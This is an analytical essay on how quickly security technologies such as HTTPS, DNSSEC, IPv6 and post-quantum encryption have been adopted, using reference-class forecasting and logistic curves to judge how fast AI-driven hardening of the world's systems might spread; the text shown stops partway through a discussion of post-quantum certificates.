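# How fast security technologies have been adopted, and what that implies for hardening the world's systems with AI

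## What can past security rollouts tell us about future ones, and how is adoption measured?

Hardening a computer system means changing it so that attacks on it fail or become much harder. Some people hope AI will make hardening cheap enough to cover the world's software and networks, by finding and repairing weaknesses before other AI systems can break in at will. A repair protects a machine only once it is running there, so somebody has to update or replace each machine in the installed base, meaning the machines people use. Remediation covers everything from learning of a weakness to having the fix running. If AI can find and repair weaknesses cheaply, how soon would the world's systems be safer?

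We can estimate how fast future security rollouts might go by timing earlier attempts to upgrade the whole internet or the software on it. Six of those attempts left usable records.

- HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that website.
- Post-quantum encryption changes the key agreement, the step in which two computers establish a shared secret key, so that a future quantum computer should not be able to break it.
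- Multi-factor authentication asks for something beyond a password at login, such as a code from a phone.
- DNSSEC adds signatures to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, so that a computer can check that an answer is genuine.
- IPv6 is the version of the Internet Protocol that has room for vastly more addresses than its predecessor, IPv4.
- Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, rule out by default the errors in which a program reads or writes memory it should not.

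IPv6 belongs in the set even though it is not really a security measure. Like most of the others, it needed a very large number of independent operators to change something, and people have measured its adoption closely since 2008.

### Forecasting from past cases

Using past cases this way is called reference-class forecasting. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that a forecaster can use their outcomes to predict it. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished information about the particular case from information about how similar cases turned out. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the author and the plot are information about the case, and the usual sales of novels are information about the class. People rely mainly on information about the case even when they have little of it. When they make plans, this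 leads them to underestimate how long things take, which Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy.

Projects overrun mostly because many things must all go right. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike happens and the weather holds. Even when each mishap is unlikely, there is a good chance that at least one will happen. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of going to schedule, all ten do so only 35% of the time. People who add a safety margin usually add too little, because they stay too close to their original estimate. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking instead "how long do such projects usually last?" Later writers call this the outside view, and call reasoning from the details of the plan the inside view.

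*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. When asked how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. The expert had known this history when making the first guess but had not used it.

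Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a three-step procedure that doesn't require predicting what will go wrong: choose a class of past projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. For British roads, the class held 172 completed projects. Planners willing to accept a one-in-five risk of going over budget had to add 32% to their cost estimate, so they would budget £132 million for a motorway they had estimated at £100 million.

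Hardening with AI looks like a good candidate for the same treatment, because the inside argument for it is a series of steps that each sound quick: a model finds the flaw, a model writes the patch, the tests pass, and the vendor ships it. This leaves out operators who never hear about the patch and devices whose makers have closed down. Internet engineers made a similar mistake with IPv6. They expected fear of running out of IPv4 addresses to move everyone across before the addresses ran out, according to *What drives technology adoption in the Internet?* (2020) from APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. In June 2020, more than 24 years after the standard, IPv6 had still not reached a quarter of users.

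Six technologies are a small class compared with 172 roads, and they are not much alike. Kahneman and Tversky described this trade-off: a broad class gives a better estimate of the distribution but mixes unlike cases, while a narrow one may not cover the range of outcomes the new case could have. Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that history may fail to predict outcomes outside all precedent. AI could well be such a case, an objection that needs separate treatment after the adoption record has been presented. Still, the burden of proof falls fairly clearly on anyone who would adjust the forecast for AI. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that adjusting a forecast because a project seems more or less risky than the others can reintroduce optimism, unless objective evidence supports the adjustment. For AI,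 that evidence would be measurements of which steps it has shortened and by how much.

### When does the clock start?

A rollout has at least three reasonable starting dates: the day a standards body published the specification, the day ordinary operators could first use the technology, and the day it came on by default, without the user or operator having to choose it.

DNSSEC shows how much the choice of starting date matters. Its first specification appeared in January 1997. Its signatures form a chain that leads up to the root of the DNS, and the root wasn't signed until July 2010, so an ordinary operator had no complete chain to check before then. In June 2020, according to APNIC, about 25% of users relied entirely on DNS servers that checked the signatures. DNSSEC therefore took 23 years to reach a quarter of users if we count from the specification, or ten if we count from the signing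 of the root. On some networks, checking is still not on by default 29 years after the specification, and the operator has to turn it on.

Deployment can begin before a standard is finished. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, turned on post-quantum encryption by default in October 2022, according to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*. NIST, the US standards agency, didn't finish its first post-quantum standards until August 2024. Measuring adoption of both technologies from the date their standards were published makes DNSSEC look slower than its operators were and post-quantum encryption look faster than it was.

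The right date from which to measure adoption depends on what AI is supposed to contribute. If AI gives operators a finished, tested fix, the fair comparison starts when operators could use DNSSEC and leaves out the years engineers spent getting it to work. If AI only speeds up the design of new defences, those years should be counted.

### A share of what?

An adoption share is the fraction of some total that uses a technology, and published figures differ mainly because they use different totals. *Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete*, an undated article from SIDN, the registry for Dutch domain names, collects several figures for HTTPS.

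| What is counted | Share using HTTPS |
| --- | --- |
| Connection requests reaching Cloudflare | 98% |
| Traffic to Google's services | 96% |
| Websites visited by a survey crawler, HTTPS as default | 86% |
| Pages loaded by Firefox users | 80% |
| All .nl domains, with a valid certificate | 48% |

A request is a message asking a server for something, and loading one page can set off dozens. Many of them go to outside services that already use encryption, which is why HTTP Archive finds a lower share of HTTPS among homepages (97.3% on mobile) than among requests. Measuring time instead of pages also changes the result. Google (2016) reported that desktop Chrome users in 2016 loaded more than half of their pages over HTTPS but spent two-thirds of their time on HTTPS pages. HTTPS is also more common in requests from people (98.9%) than in requests from automated programs (88.3%), according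 to TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data.

Weighting adoption by traffic hides the long tail of small, old or neglected systems that adopt last or never, because they receive so few requests. Counting each site equally makes them visible. W3Techs' *Usage of Default protocol https as site element broken down by ranking* (2026) reports that HTTPS is the default on 96.5% of the thousand most popular websites, 93.6% of the top million and 90.1% of all those surveyed, so the share without it nearly triples between the first group and the last. The gap is wider early in a rollout. For HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol, *A Long Way to the Top* (2018) found adoption of around 35% or more in lists of the top thousand sites, up to 26.6% in lists of the top million, and 7.84% across all .com, .net and .org domains.

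The traffic-weighted figure is the right one for estimating whether a user's next page view will be private. It is close to useless for counting the targets left to an attacker, since software can scan the internet for weak servers regardless of how popular they are. Counting every domain, however, overstates the number of targets. About 30% of .nl names are parked, meaning they have no real website, and SIDN thinks this explains much of its 48% figure.

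Counts of IPv6 users have the same problem. In April 2026, Google measured IPv6 use at 50% among its own users, while APNIC's figure was 42%. APNIC runs its test through online advertisements, then weights each country by its estimated number of internet users so that countries that happened to see more advertisements don't count for too much (APNIC, *Google hits 50% IPv6*, 2026). *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) gives 43% as the average of four sources. But IPv6 carried about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks hand data to one another, according to the network engineer Bush (*More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, 2026).

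Adoption of post-quantum encryption can differ between the two ends of a connection. In February 2026, more than 60% of the traffic reaching Cloudflare from users supported it, but only about 10% of its customers' own servers did, according to Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026).

Even within one dataset, the adoption rate depends on which domains are counted. In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned a million domains three times. Of the 684,494 that answered every scan using TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic, 49% used post-quantum key agreement by default in March 2026. The share drops to 44% if the count includes another 74,585 domains that refused TLS 1.3, which post-quantum key agreement requires. The same adopters make up 34% of the full million,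 many of which did not respond at all.

Adoption of multi-factor authentication can be measured by counting people or accounts. Someone with forty accounts who uses it only for email counts as an adopter in a survey of users, but in a survey of accounts only one of their forty counts as protected.

### The adoption curve and the 10-to-90 time

Comparing rollouts also takes a common measure of speed. Adoption often follows an S-shape, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

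p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here p is the adoption share at time t, t₀ is the date when it passes 50%, and r sets the steepness. The curve follows if growth is proportional both to the share that has adopted and to the share that has not. Growth is therefore slow at first, because there are few adopters to copy, and slows again near the end because few holdouts are left to convert.

An S-curve is hard to judge by eye, so analysts straighten it. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters, p/(1−p), grows exponentially, as *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) points out for power generation. Its logarithm, the log-odds, is therefore a straight line:

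ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(t − t₀)

The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, an 81-fold increase. The 10-to-90 time is therefore ln(81)/r, or about 4.39/r.

In an invented example, a login technology protects 20% of accounts in year 0 and 50% in year 2. The odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four in two years, so they double every year and r is ln(2), about 0.69. The 10-to-90 time is 4.39/0.69, or 6.3 years. The curve predicts 67% in year 3, 80% in year 4 and 89% in year 5. Going from 90% to 99% takes about another three and a half years.

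The window an author has used is worth checking. Levinson, in *The 'b's' Knees* (2026), shows that several common ways of marking the fast stage of a logistic curve amount to different percentage windows. One runs from about 21% to 79%, and would give 3.8 years for the same invented rollout. Levinson's windows are percentages of the ceiling at which the curve levels off. For hardening, 10% and 90% of all systems are more useful thresholds, since a technology that stalls at 60% leaves 40% of systems exposed, however quickly it got there.

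Forecasts most easily go wrong in estimating the ceiling, the final level of adoption. The formula above assumes that everyone eventually adopts. Suppose instead that the login technology will never pass 60%. A curve with that ceiling fits the same two data points exactly, but it predicts 59% adoption in year 4 instead of 80%, and almost no growth after that. Two points are not enough to show which curve is right, and a few more early points may not be either. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies* (2023) cautions that estimates of the ceiling can be unstable when a technology has little history. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) notes that the fit becomes dependable only once the curve is well advanced, when there is less left to forecast. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) avoids estimating the ceiling by setting it in advance at the entire car fleet. This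 makes the fit stable but assumes that every car will eventually be electric.

Real rollouts also stall and reverse, which a logistic curve cannot do. The share of users whose DNS lookups were checked with DNSSEC levelled off in 2016, fell during 2017 and began rising again in 2018. IPv6 growth nearly stopped in 2018 and again in 2020. Google's measure of IPv6 adoption reached 49.56% in June 2025, then took nine months to pass 50%.

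A slowdown in the middle of a rollout causes the largest forecast errors, because that is where the adoption curve should be steepest. In the scans by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, default post-quantum key agreement rose from 31.3% of the stable set of domains in July 2025 to 47.4% in November, but only to 49.2% by March 2026. A logistic curve fitted to the first two scans gives a 10-to-90 time of about two years, while one fitted to the last two gives about twenty, and neither estimate deserves much trust. By March, more than 75% of the domains whose encryption is probably managed by a hosting or delivery company supported the technology, compared with less than 10% of those whose owners probably manage it themselves. The most likely explanation for the slowdown is that the total combines two rollouts, one that a few companies had largely completed by November and another that had barely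 started.

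## How did HTTPS go from a minority of page loads to nearly all of them?

Of the six technologies, HTTPS has come closest to universal adoption. Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, introduced it around 1994. Twenty years later most page loads were still unencrypted, but within about five more years nearly all of them used HTTPS.

Without encryption, anyone who controls part of the network between a browser and a website, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi or an internet provider, can read the pages and alter them, for example to insert advertisements. HTTPS prevents both, and the site's certificate lets the browser check that it has reached the real site. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, notes that an eavesdropper can still see the name of the site and that HTTPS does nothing about flaws in the site's own code.

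### Getting a certificate by hand

At first, websites used HTTPS mainly for card payments and passwords. Most other site owners saw no need for it, and setting it up was expensive and tedious. A site needed a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a domain. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* that in 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate.

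To get a certificate, an administrator had to choose among confusing products, generate a secret key, send the certificate authority a signing request, prove control of the domain through the authority's own manual steps, and pay. The certificate sometimes took days to arrive. Installing it often took more than an hour, and the administrator had to repeat the whole process every year or so. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found administrators had configured only 45% of certificates correctly, and about 13% so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site. About 20% of trusted certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

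A free certificate would not have been enough to move some sites to HTTPS. Browsers block insecure scripts on a secure page, so a site that switched needed its advertisers to switch too. In *The encrypted web is coming*, Helme thought advertising was probably one of the biggest obstacles, and noted that many hosting companies sold HTTPS as a premium extra. Some hosts gave their customers no way to turn it on.

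### What changed between 2010 and 2018

In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. Many sites encrypted only the login page, then recognised the user by a cookie, a small file that the browser sent unencrypted with every request. Firesheep collected those cookies on open Wi-Fi and let its user take over a stranger's Facebook account with a double click. Specialists had known about the attack for years, but Firesheep made it easy enough for anyone to carry out. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents on mass surveillance by US and British intelligence agencies. Felt and colleagues trace the industry's push for HTTPS to public attention to surveillance and tampering, and many large websites responded by making HTTPS their default.

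In August 2014, Google began using HTTPS as a minor signal in ranking search results. The next month, Cloudflare gave free certificates to all its customers, including those on its free plan, and turned encryption on for them. This protected the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare, but not necessarily the one between Cloudflare and the site's own server.

Meanwhile, engineers at Mozilla (the maker of Firefox), the University of Michigan, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) had started Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues free certificates. They wanted the web to be close to 100% HTTPS within about five years, which they thought was the fastest possible pace. Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025) lists one more aim: "avoid IPv6/DNSSEC timelines!" Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate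 on 14 September 2015 and opened to the public that December.

Browsers and phones accept certificates only from authorities on a built-in list, and old devices can take years to receive an updated list. Let's Encrypt avoided the wait by getting IdenTrust, an authority already on the lists, to vouch for its certificates. A website could then switch to HTTPS without its visitors changing anything. DANE, an alternative built on DNSSEC, needed browsers to add support first. No major browser did, and almost no servers adopted it.

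Let's Encrypt replaced the manual work with a protocol called ACME, which runs between a program on the website's server and the authority:

1. The program creates a key pair for an account and registers the public half with the authority.
2. It sends an order listing the domain names that the certificate should cover.
3. The authority replies with a random token and a choice of tests.
4. In the most common test, the program places a file containing the token at a fixed address on the website.
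5. The authority fetches that address. If the right token is there, the applicant must control what the domain publishes.
6. The program sends a signing request with the site's public key, and the authority returns the certificate.

Some programs, such as Certbot, then also install the certificate and adjust the server's settings. The program renews a certificate by ordering a new one the same way before the old one expires. An attacker who can reroute the authority's request in step 5 could still pass the test without controlling the domain.

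Let's Encrypt made its certificates valid for only 90 days, partly to push site owners to automate renewal. This seems to have worked. In January 2019, 2.2% of top-million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates had let them expire, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

Aas and colleagues argue that automation and free certificates depended on each other. A certificate authority that charges nothing can't employ people to check applicants, and a hosting company can't easily switch on HTTPS for a million customers if it has to pay for each certificate. By 2019 around 200 hosting providers had built Let's Encrypt into their services.

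Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018 (Willison, *10 Years of Let's Encrypt*, 2025). These counts overstate adoption, at least early on. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54% of domains were using the certificates they had obtained.

Browser makers also gave site owners reasons to switch. They restricted powerful new features to HTTPS pages, including service workers, which let a site work offline. The share of 100 leading non-Google sites that used HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017, and Felt and colleagues think demand for such features helps explain the rise. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who typed passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. In July 2018 Chrome started labelling every HTTP page "Not secure".

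### How fast, and how complete?

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports Chrome data in which HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page loads in 2015, depending on the operating system, to 95–99% around 2020. Progress has largely stopped since. A logistic curve through the middle of both ranges implies that HTTPS took about five and a half years to go from 10% to 90% of page loads, though other values within the ranges give four to seven years.

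That curve covers only the later part of the rollout. Extrapolated backwards, it puts HTTPS at 10% in about 2013, when the technology was almost 20 years old. As with DNSSEC, the adoption time depends on the starting date. HTTPS reached 95% of Chrome page loads about 26 years after its introduction, but only about five years after small sites could first get certificates free and automatically.

Firefox's long-running series shows a much lower share. ISRG (2019), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, reported that it rose from 39% at the start of 2016 to over 80% by 2019, and six years later it was still about 80%. Most of the shortfall is a measurement problem. Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues found in *The State of https Adoption on the Web* that the old series undercounts HTTPS because of how it handles cases such as errors, redirects and cached pages. Using a new measure and data from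 over 140 million Firefox users in early 2025, they got 92.1%.

Another 5.5% of page loads went to local addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Only 2.4% were unencrypted visits to ordinary websites. Excluding local addresses, about 97.5% of Firefox page loads used HTTPS, close to Chrome's share on most systems.

| Operating system | Chrome, public sites only | Firefox, all page loads | Firefox, without local addresses |
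| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows | 98% | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Mac | over 99% | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| Linux | nearly 97% | 86.4% | 96.5% |
| Android | over 99% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

Some of the differences in HTTPS share between browsers come from how page loads are counted and how people browse. Felt and colleagues describe two people who search Google, over HTTPS, and visit the same nine HTTP sites from the results. HTTPS accounts for 10% of page loads for the person who opens each site in a new tab, and 50% for the person who returns to Google each time with the back button.

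Geography partly explains why some page loads still don't use HTTPS. In the 2025 Firefox data, HTTPS made up 96.8% of page loads in North America, 80.5% in Africa and 51.2% in Sudan. Kerschbaumer and colleagues suggest that the global figure flattened partly because more people in poorer countries came online. The pattern was different in 2017, when India was slightly ahead of Germany, and Japan, South Korea and China lagged behind. Japan and South Korea have since passed 90%, so a country far behind can catch up within eight years.

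Small sites adopted HTTPS more slowly than large ones. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, by Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), reports that in August 2017, 60% of the 10,000 most popular sites supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the rest of the top million. A site's age and server software made almost no difference, though the researchers had expected newer sites to do better. The hosting company and the price mattered much more.

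Among these smaller sites, 80.6% of those on Cloudflare supported HTTPS, which was free and automatic there. The share was 23.8% at GoDaddy, which charged extra for HTTPS on most plans, and 25.4% among sites whose owners ran their own servers. Owners who care about security may be more likely to choose Cloudflare, so Cloudflare may not have caused all of this very large difference. Owners of small sites were also about four times as likely as owners of large sites to use Let's Encrypt.

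### How much credit does Let's Encrypt deserve?

Josh Aas, who runs ISRG, wrote in *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025) that Let's Encrypt "can't claim all the credit" for the rise of HTTPS. Kerschbaumer and colleagues go further and say that no single event or mechanism produced it. The evidence allows a somewhat more specific answer, which depends on whether we count page loads or websites.

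Let's Encrypt directly contributed little to the growth in HTTPS page loads. In 2019, after HTTPS's share of page loads had risen by about 40 percentage points, Let's Encrypt certificates secured only 3.6% of new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Until that July, none of the 100 most popular sites used one. Of the sites that had stayed in the top million since 2015 and used Let's Encrypt by 2019, three-quarters had previously had HTTPS through another certificate authority. Most of the growth in HTTPS page loads therefore came from large sites that could always have afforded a certificate. Their incentives changed because of public concern about surveillance, the features they would miss without HTTPS, and the prospect of browser warnings.

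Let's Encrypt was central to the adoption of HTTPS by websites. By January 2019 it had issued certificates for 58% of the domain names with working HTTPS, more than all other certificate authorities combined, and most of its users were new to HTTPS. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) found that Let's Encrypt was already succeeding at the cheap end of the hosting market in its first year.

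Hosting companies were responsible for much of the adoption of Let's Encrypt. About half of the domains with its certificates got them through cPanel, a control panel that hosts install for their customers. The hosting group that owns Bluehost and HostGator accounted for 27% of the publicly reachable names. Many owners of small sites probably never made a decision about HTTPS.

Even without Let's Encrypt, the hosts would have had another route to free certificates, since Cloudflare began offering them a year earlier. But the largest paid authorities charged at least as much in 2019 as in 2015, which suggests that the market would not soon have made certificates cheap by itself. Free certificates also helped browser makers, who would have found it much harder to defend labelling every HTTP page "Not secure" if a certificate had still cost $178 a year.

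### The last few per cent

Local addresses make up the largest share of the remaining HTTP page loads in Chrome's data. Every home network can have a device at 192.168.0.1, so nobody owns that address and no authority can certify it. Leaving out such addresses raises the HTTPS share on Linux, which many developers use, from 84% to nearly 97%. HTTP connections to local addresses are less dangerous than those to public sites, because an attacker has to be on the same local network to tamper with them.

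Many of the other insecure page loads last only a moment. A user follows an old HTTP link, and the site immediately redirects the browser to its HTTPS version. The "Not secure" label never appears, but the first request crosses the network unprotected. A site can tell browsers to use HTTPS on every later visit, but that doesn't protect the first one. Browsers therefore carry a list of sites that they contact only over HTTPS. In early 2025 it had about 106,000 entries, a tiny fraction of the sites on the web.

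Neglect is another reason sites stay on HTTP. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads, and Thompson and colleagues report that for many of them the switch "isn't disproportionately hard, but simply has not received attention". Other sites have no active owner to contact. Mozilla's engineers estimate that millions of old websites are reachable only over HTTP, and they oppose blocking these sites because the content would be lost.

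The remaining insecure page loads matter more than their share suggests, because an attacker on the network needs only one. By intercepting it, the attacker can send the browser to a page of their own, which may carry malware or a fake login form. Google says that software for this is readily available and that attackers have used the method against chosen targets. If 2% of page loads were insecure and spread evenly, someone who loaded 100 pages would have an 87% chance of hitting at least one. But insecure loads are concentrated on certain sites, so many people go for weeks without one, and an attacker may have to wait.

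Chrome had offered a setting since 2022 that shows a warning before opening an HTTP page, but few people look for such settings. Only about two million people ever turned on Firefox's equivalent, and about a third of them turned it off again. In October 2025 Google announced that it would turn the warning on by default for public sites a year later, with Chrome 154. It first ran a trial in which the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. It then planned to turn the warning on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection.

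Chrome shipped the default on schedule, and DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues confirmed on 21 October 2026 that all users had it (*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026). Chrome now asks for permission before connecting over HTTP, whereas the old label appeared only after the data had gone out. It asks again only if the user hasn't visited the site for at least two weeks, and it exempts local addresses.

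*Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports early data showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning about insecure sites in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. These figures suggest the change has annoyed few users, but they don't measure how many neglected sites have switched to HTTPS as a result. Google expects warnings to become rarer as sites switch. The order of events is probably important too. Google could make the warning a default because so few sites were left to trigger it, whereas in 2015 it would have interrupted more than half of page loads.

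### Certificates that expire sooner

Browser makers and certificate authorities are now putting pressure on people who still install certificates by hand. In April 2025 their joint rule-making body, the CA/Browser Forum, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of a certificate, which was then 398 days. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. According to APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026), shorter lifetimes improve security because a certificate issued by mistake stops working sooner, and browsers depend less on checking lists of cancelled certificates.

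The shorter limit also makes manual renewal impractical, because a 47-day certificate needs replacing about eight times a year. A company that spends an hour replacing each of its 200 certificates would go from about 180 hours of work a year to more than 1,500. Automatic renewal removes almost all of this extra work, and Let's Encrypt now plans to offer optional certificates that last only six days.

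Automated sites can also respond faster when the rules change. In December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting one common type of certificate authority key on 15 March 2027, as part of its faster move to post-quantum encryption. Affected sites have 102 days to replace their certificates before Chrome starts showing visitors a full-page warning. A site that renews automatically can get its replacement at the next renewal once its certificate authority has switched keys, while an owner who installs certificates by hand has to hear about the deadline first.

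## Why did post-quantum encryption spread quickly in browsers and slowly elsewhere?

HTTPS relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do a few kinds of calculation far faster. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that a large quantum computer could use to break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most secure connections still depend on in some way.

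No quantum computer can break today's encryption yet. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that, as of October 2025, the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15. But an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a large enough quantum computer exists. Medical records and diplomatic cables may still be worth reading by then, though card numbers will probably have expired.

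Defenders have to replace the key agreement and the signatures in certificates, but not the cipher that encrypts the data once both sides have a key. The key agreement is more urgent, because an eavesdropper can store traffic today and decrypt it once quantum computers can break today's cryptography, a date often called Q-day. Every day without post-quantum key agreement adds to the traffic that could be exposed this way. New certificates only have to be in place by Q-day, because an attacker can't use a quantum computer to forge signatures and impersonate a bank's website before then.

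### Eight years of preparation

Google's Chrome team ran its first experiment with post-quantum key agreement in July 2016. That year NIST opened a public competition to choose standard algorithms. Cryptographers submitted 82 designs and spent the next six years trying to break them. In 2022 NIST picked one design for key agreement, now called ML-KEM, and three for signatures. It published ML-KEM and two of the signature schemes as standards in August 2024.

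Google and Cloudflare tested two early post-quantum candidates on real connections in 2018. One was fast enough, but the size of the new keys stopped a small share of users from connecting to some sites. A browser's opening message in a secure connection had almost always fitted into a single network packet. The older key agreement needs only 64 bytes in total, but the post-quantum version now in use adds about 1,200 bytes to the opening message alone, so the message may need a second packet.

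The protocol had always allowed longer opening messages, but nobody sent them, so some makers of network equipment wrote software that assumed the message would fit in a single packet. Their products broke the connection when a second packet arrived. Engineers call it ossification when a protocol becomes hard to change because equipment depends on how people happen to use it. Chrome's engineers had to find the makers of the faulty products and persuade them to issue fixes, which their customers then had to install.

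Cloudflare thinks Chrome would probably have begun its rollout five years earlier without these failures. That is possible but seems like an overestimate. In 2019 NIST was still three years from choosing an algorithm, and in 2022 researchers completely broke one of the two candidates from the 2018 test. An earlier rollout would have used a provisional algorithm and needed a second change later. But Chrome eventually began its rollout before the standard was finished anyway. The risk of using a provisional algorithm was also small, because browsers combine the new key agreement with the old one, and an attacker has to break both.

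### Two years of fast growth

Browser makers could spread post-quantum encryption quickly because they are gatekeepers, meaning that one decision by them changes millions of systems. Their users only had to accept an update. Chrome turned on post-quantum key agreement for 10% of desktop users in November 2023 and for all of them in March 2024. Chrome on Android followed that November, after Google had given more thought to slow mobile connections, and Firefox turned it on for desktop the same month. Apple included it in the operating systems it released in autumn 2025. By then many of the most visited servers already supported it, since Cloudflare had switched its own in October 2022 and Google had switched most of its servers in 2023.

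Cloudflare's data give the longest record of this adoption. In the table below, the middle column is weighted by human traffic, and the right-hand column counts each customer's server once.

| Date | Traffic from people to Cloudflare | Customers' servers behind Cloudflare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | – | 0.5% |
| Early 2024 | 1.8% | little changed |
| October 2025 | just over 50% | 3.7% |
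| February 2026 | over 60% | about 10% |
| April 2026 | over 65% | – |
| September 2026 | about 70% | about 15% |
| December 2026 | 73% | – |

The September figures come from GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026), and the latest figure comes from its *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

A logistic curve through the early 2024 and October 2025 figures gives a 10-to-90 time of a little under two years, compared with about five and a half for HTTPS page loads. The estimate is rough, partly because the 1.8% Cloudflare reported in 2024 was a share of all TLS 1.3 connections, including those from automated programs. Growth has slowed since October 2025. A curve through the figures for that month and December 2026 gives a 10-to-90 time of almost five years and reaches 90% in the spring of 2028. The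 most likely reason is that people who install updates to the major browsers already have post-quantum encryption, and those who remain have old phones and computers.

Post-quantum key agreement covered half of the traffic from people 19 months after Chrome made it the default on desktop, but more than nine years after the first experiment. Most of those nine years went into choosing an algorithm and dealing with faulty equipment, which the adoption curve doesn't show.

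### Where each operator has to act

In September 2023 Cloudflare offered post-quantum key agreement on its connections to its customers' servers, known as origins. Two years later only 3.7% of origins supported it. Cloudflare attributes the low share to origins being much more diverse than browsers, which means many more people have to act to raise it.

In many cases, server operators can adopt post-quantum encryption by installing an update. OpenSSL, a software library that many servers use for encryption, turned on the new key agreement by default in April 2025. Operators who move to a current version may get it without noticing, but old servers left running will not have it. In scans by Jan Schaumann, support among the top 100,000 domains rose from 28% to 39% in the six months to September 2025. Large providers such as Amazon, Google and Squarespace accounted for much of the increase,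 and sites whose owners run their own servers contributed a small share.

The 15% figure for origins means that most origins still use a key agreement that a quantum computer could break. It counts busy and quiet servers equally, so it doesn't show that most visits lose their protection between Cloudflare and the site.

Ossification affects origins too. Cloudflare can send its post-quantum key to the origin immediately, or it can first propose the new method and send the key only if the origin accepts. Every origin it scanned worked with the second approach, which is slower because it requires an extra exchange of messages. The faster approach would have broken 0.05% of connections. Cloudflare considered that too many for a default setting, so it used the slower one. It has since begun testing what each origin supports and choosing the method accordingly, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum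 encryption adoption from AS45*.

Cloudflare found its own internal connections the hardest to upgrade. In 2023 it asked every engineering team to stop other work, list the connections its products made, and upgrade them. Most upgrades were simple, and many teams found that routine updates had already upgraded their connections, though finding this out could take a long time. In October 2025 some connections still had not been upgraded. Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was building an AI tool to find the cryptography in its own code. A hospital or a water utility will probably find the migration harder than Cloudflare did, since Cloudflare had helped to test the technology in 2018.

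Outside the web, even compatible products can be scarce. Goldberg and Voci, in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, give the example of IPsec, a protocol that companies use to link their networks. Without an agreed standard, equipment makers shipped incompatible versions of post-quantum key agreement, which delayed the migration by years. Engineers working on TLS, however, settled on one combination of old and new methods, and deployment followed quickly.

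The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists post-quantum versions of browsers, web servers and cloud platforms as "widely available", but not those of routers, firewalls, email servers or databases. For old equipment that can't be upgraded, operators can route traffic through a tunnel with post-quantum encryption, as Cloudflare's Sharon Goldberg recommends in Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*. This protects data crossing the internet but doesn't change the equipment itself.

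### Why certificates are harder

A browser and a server can each add post-quantum key agreement whenever they like. If both have it they use it, and otherwise they fall back to the old method. Certificates involve more parties, and several of them have to wait for the others:

1. Standards bodies have to agree on a format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, took almost a year to settle two details of certificates based on ML-DSA, the leading signature scheme. In October 2025 its draft for certificates that combine old and new signatures still contained 18 variants.
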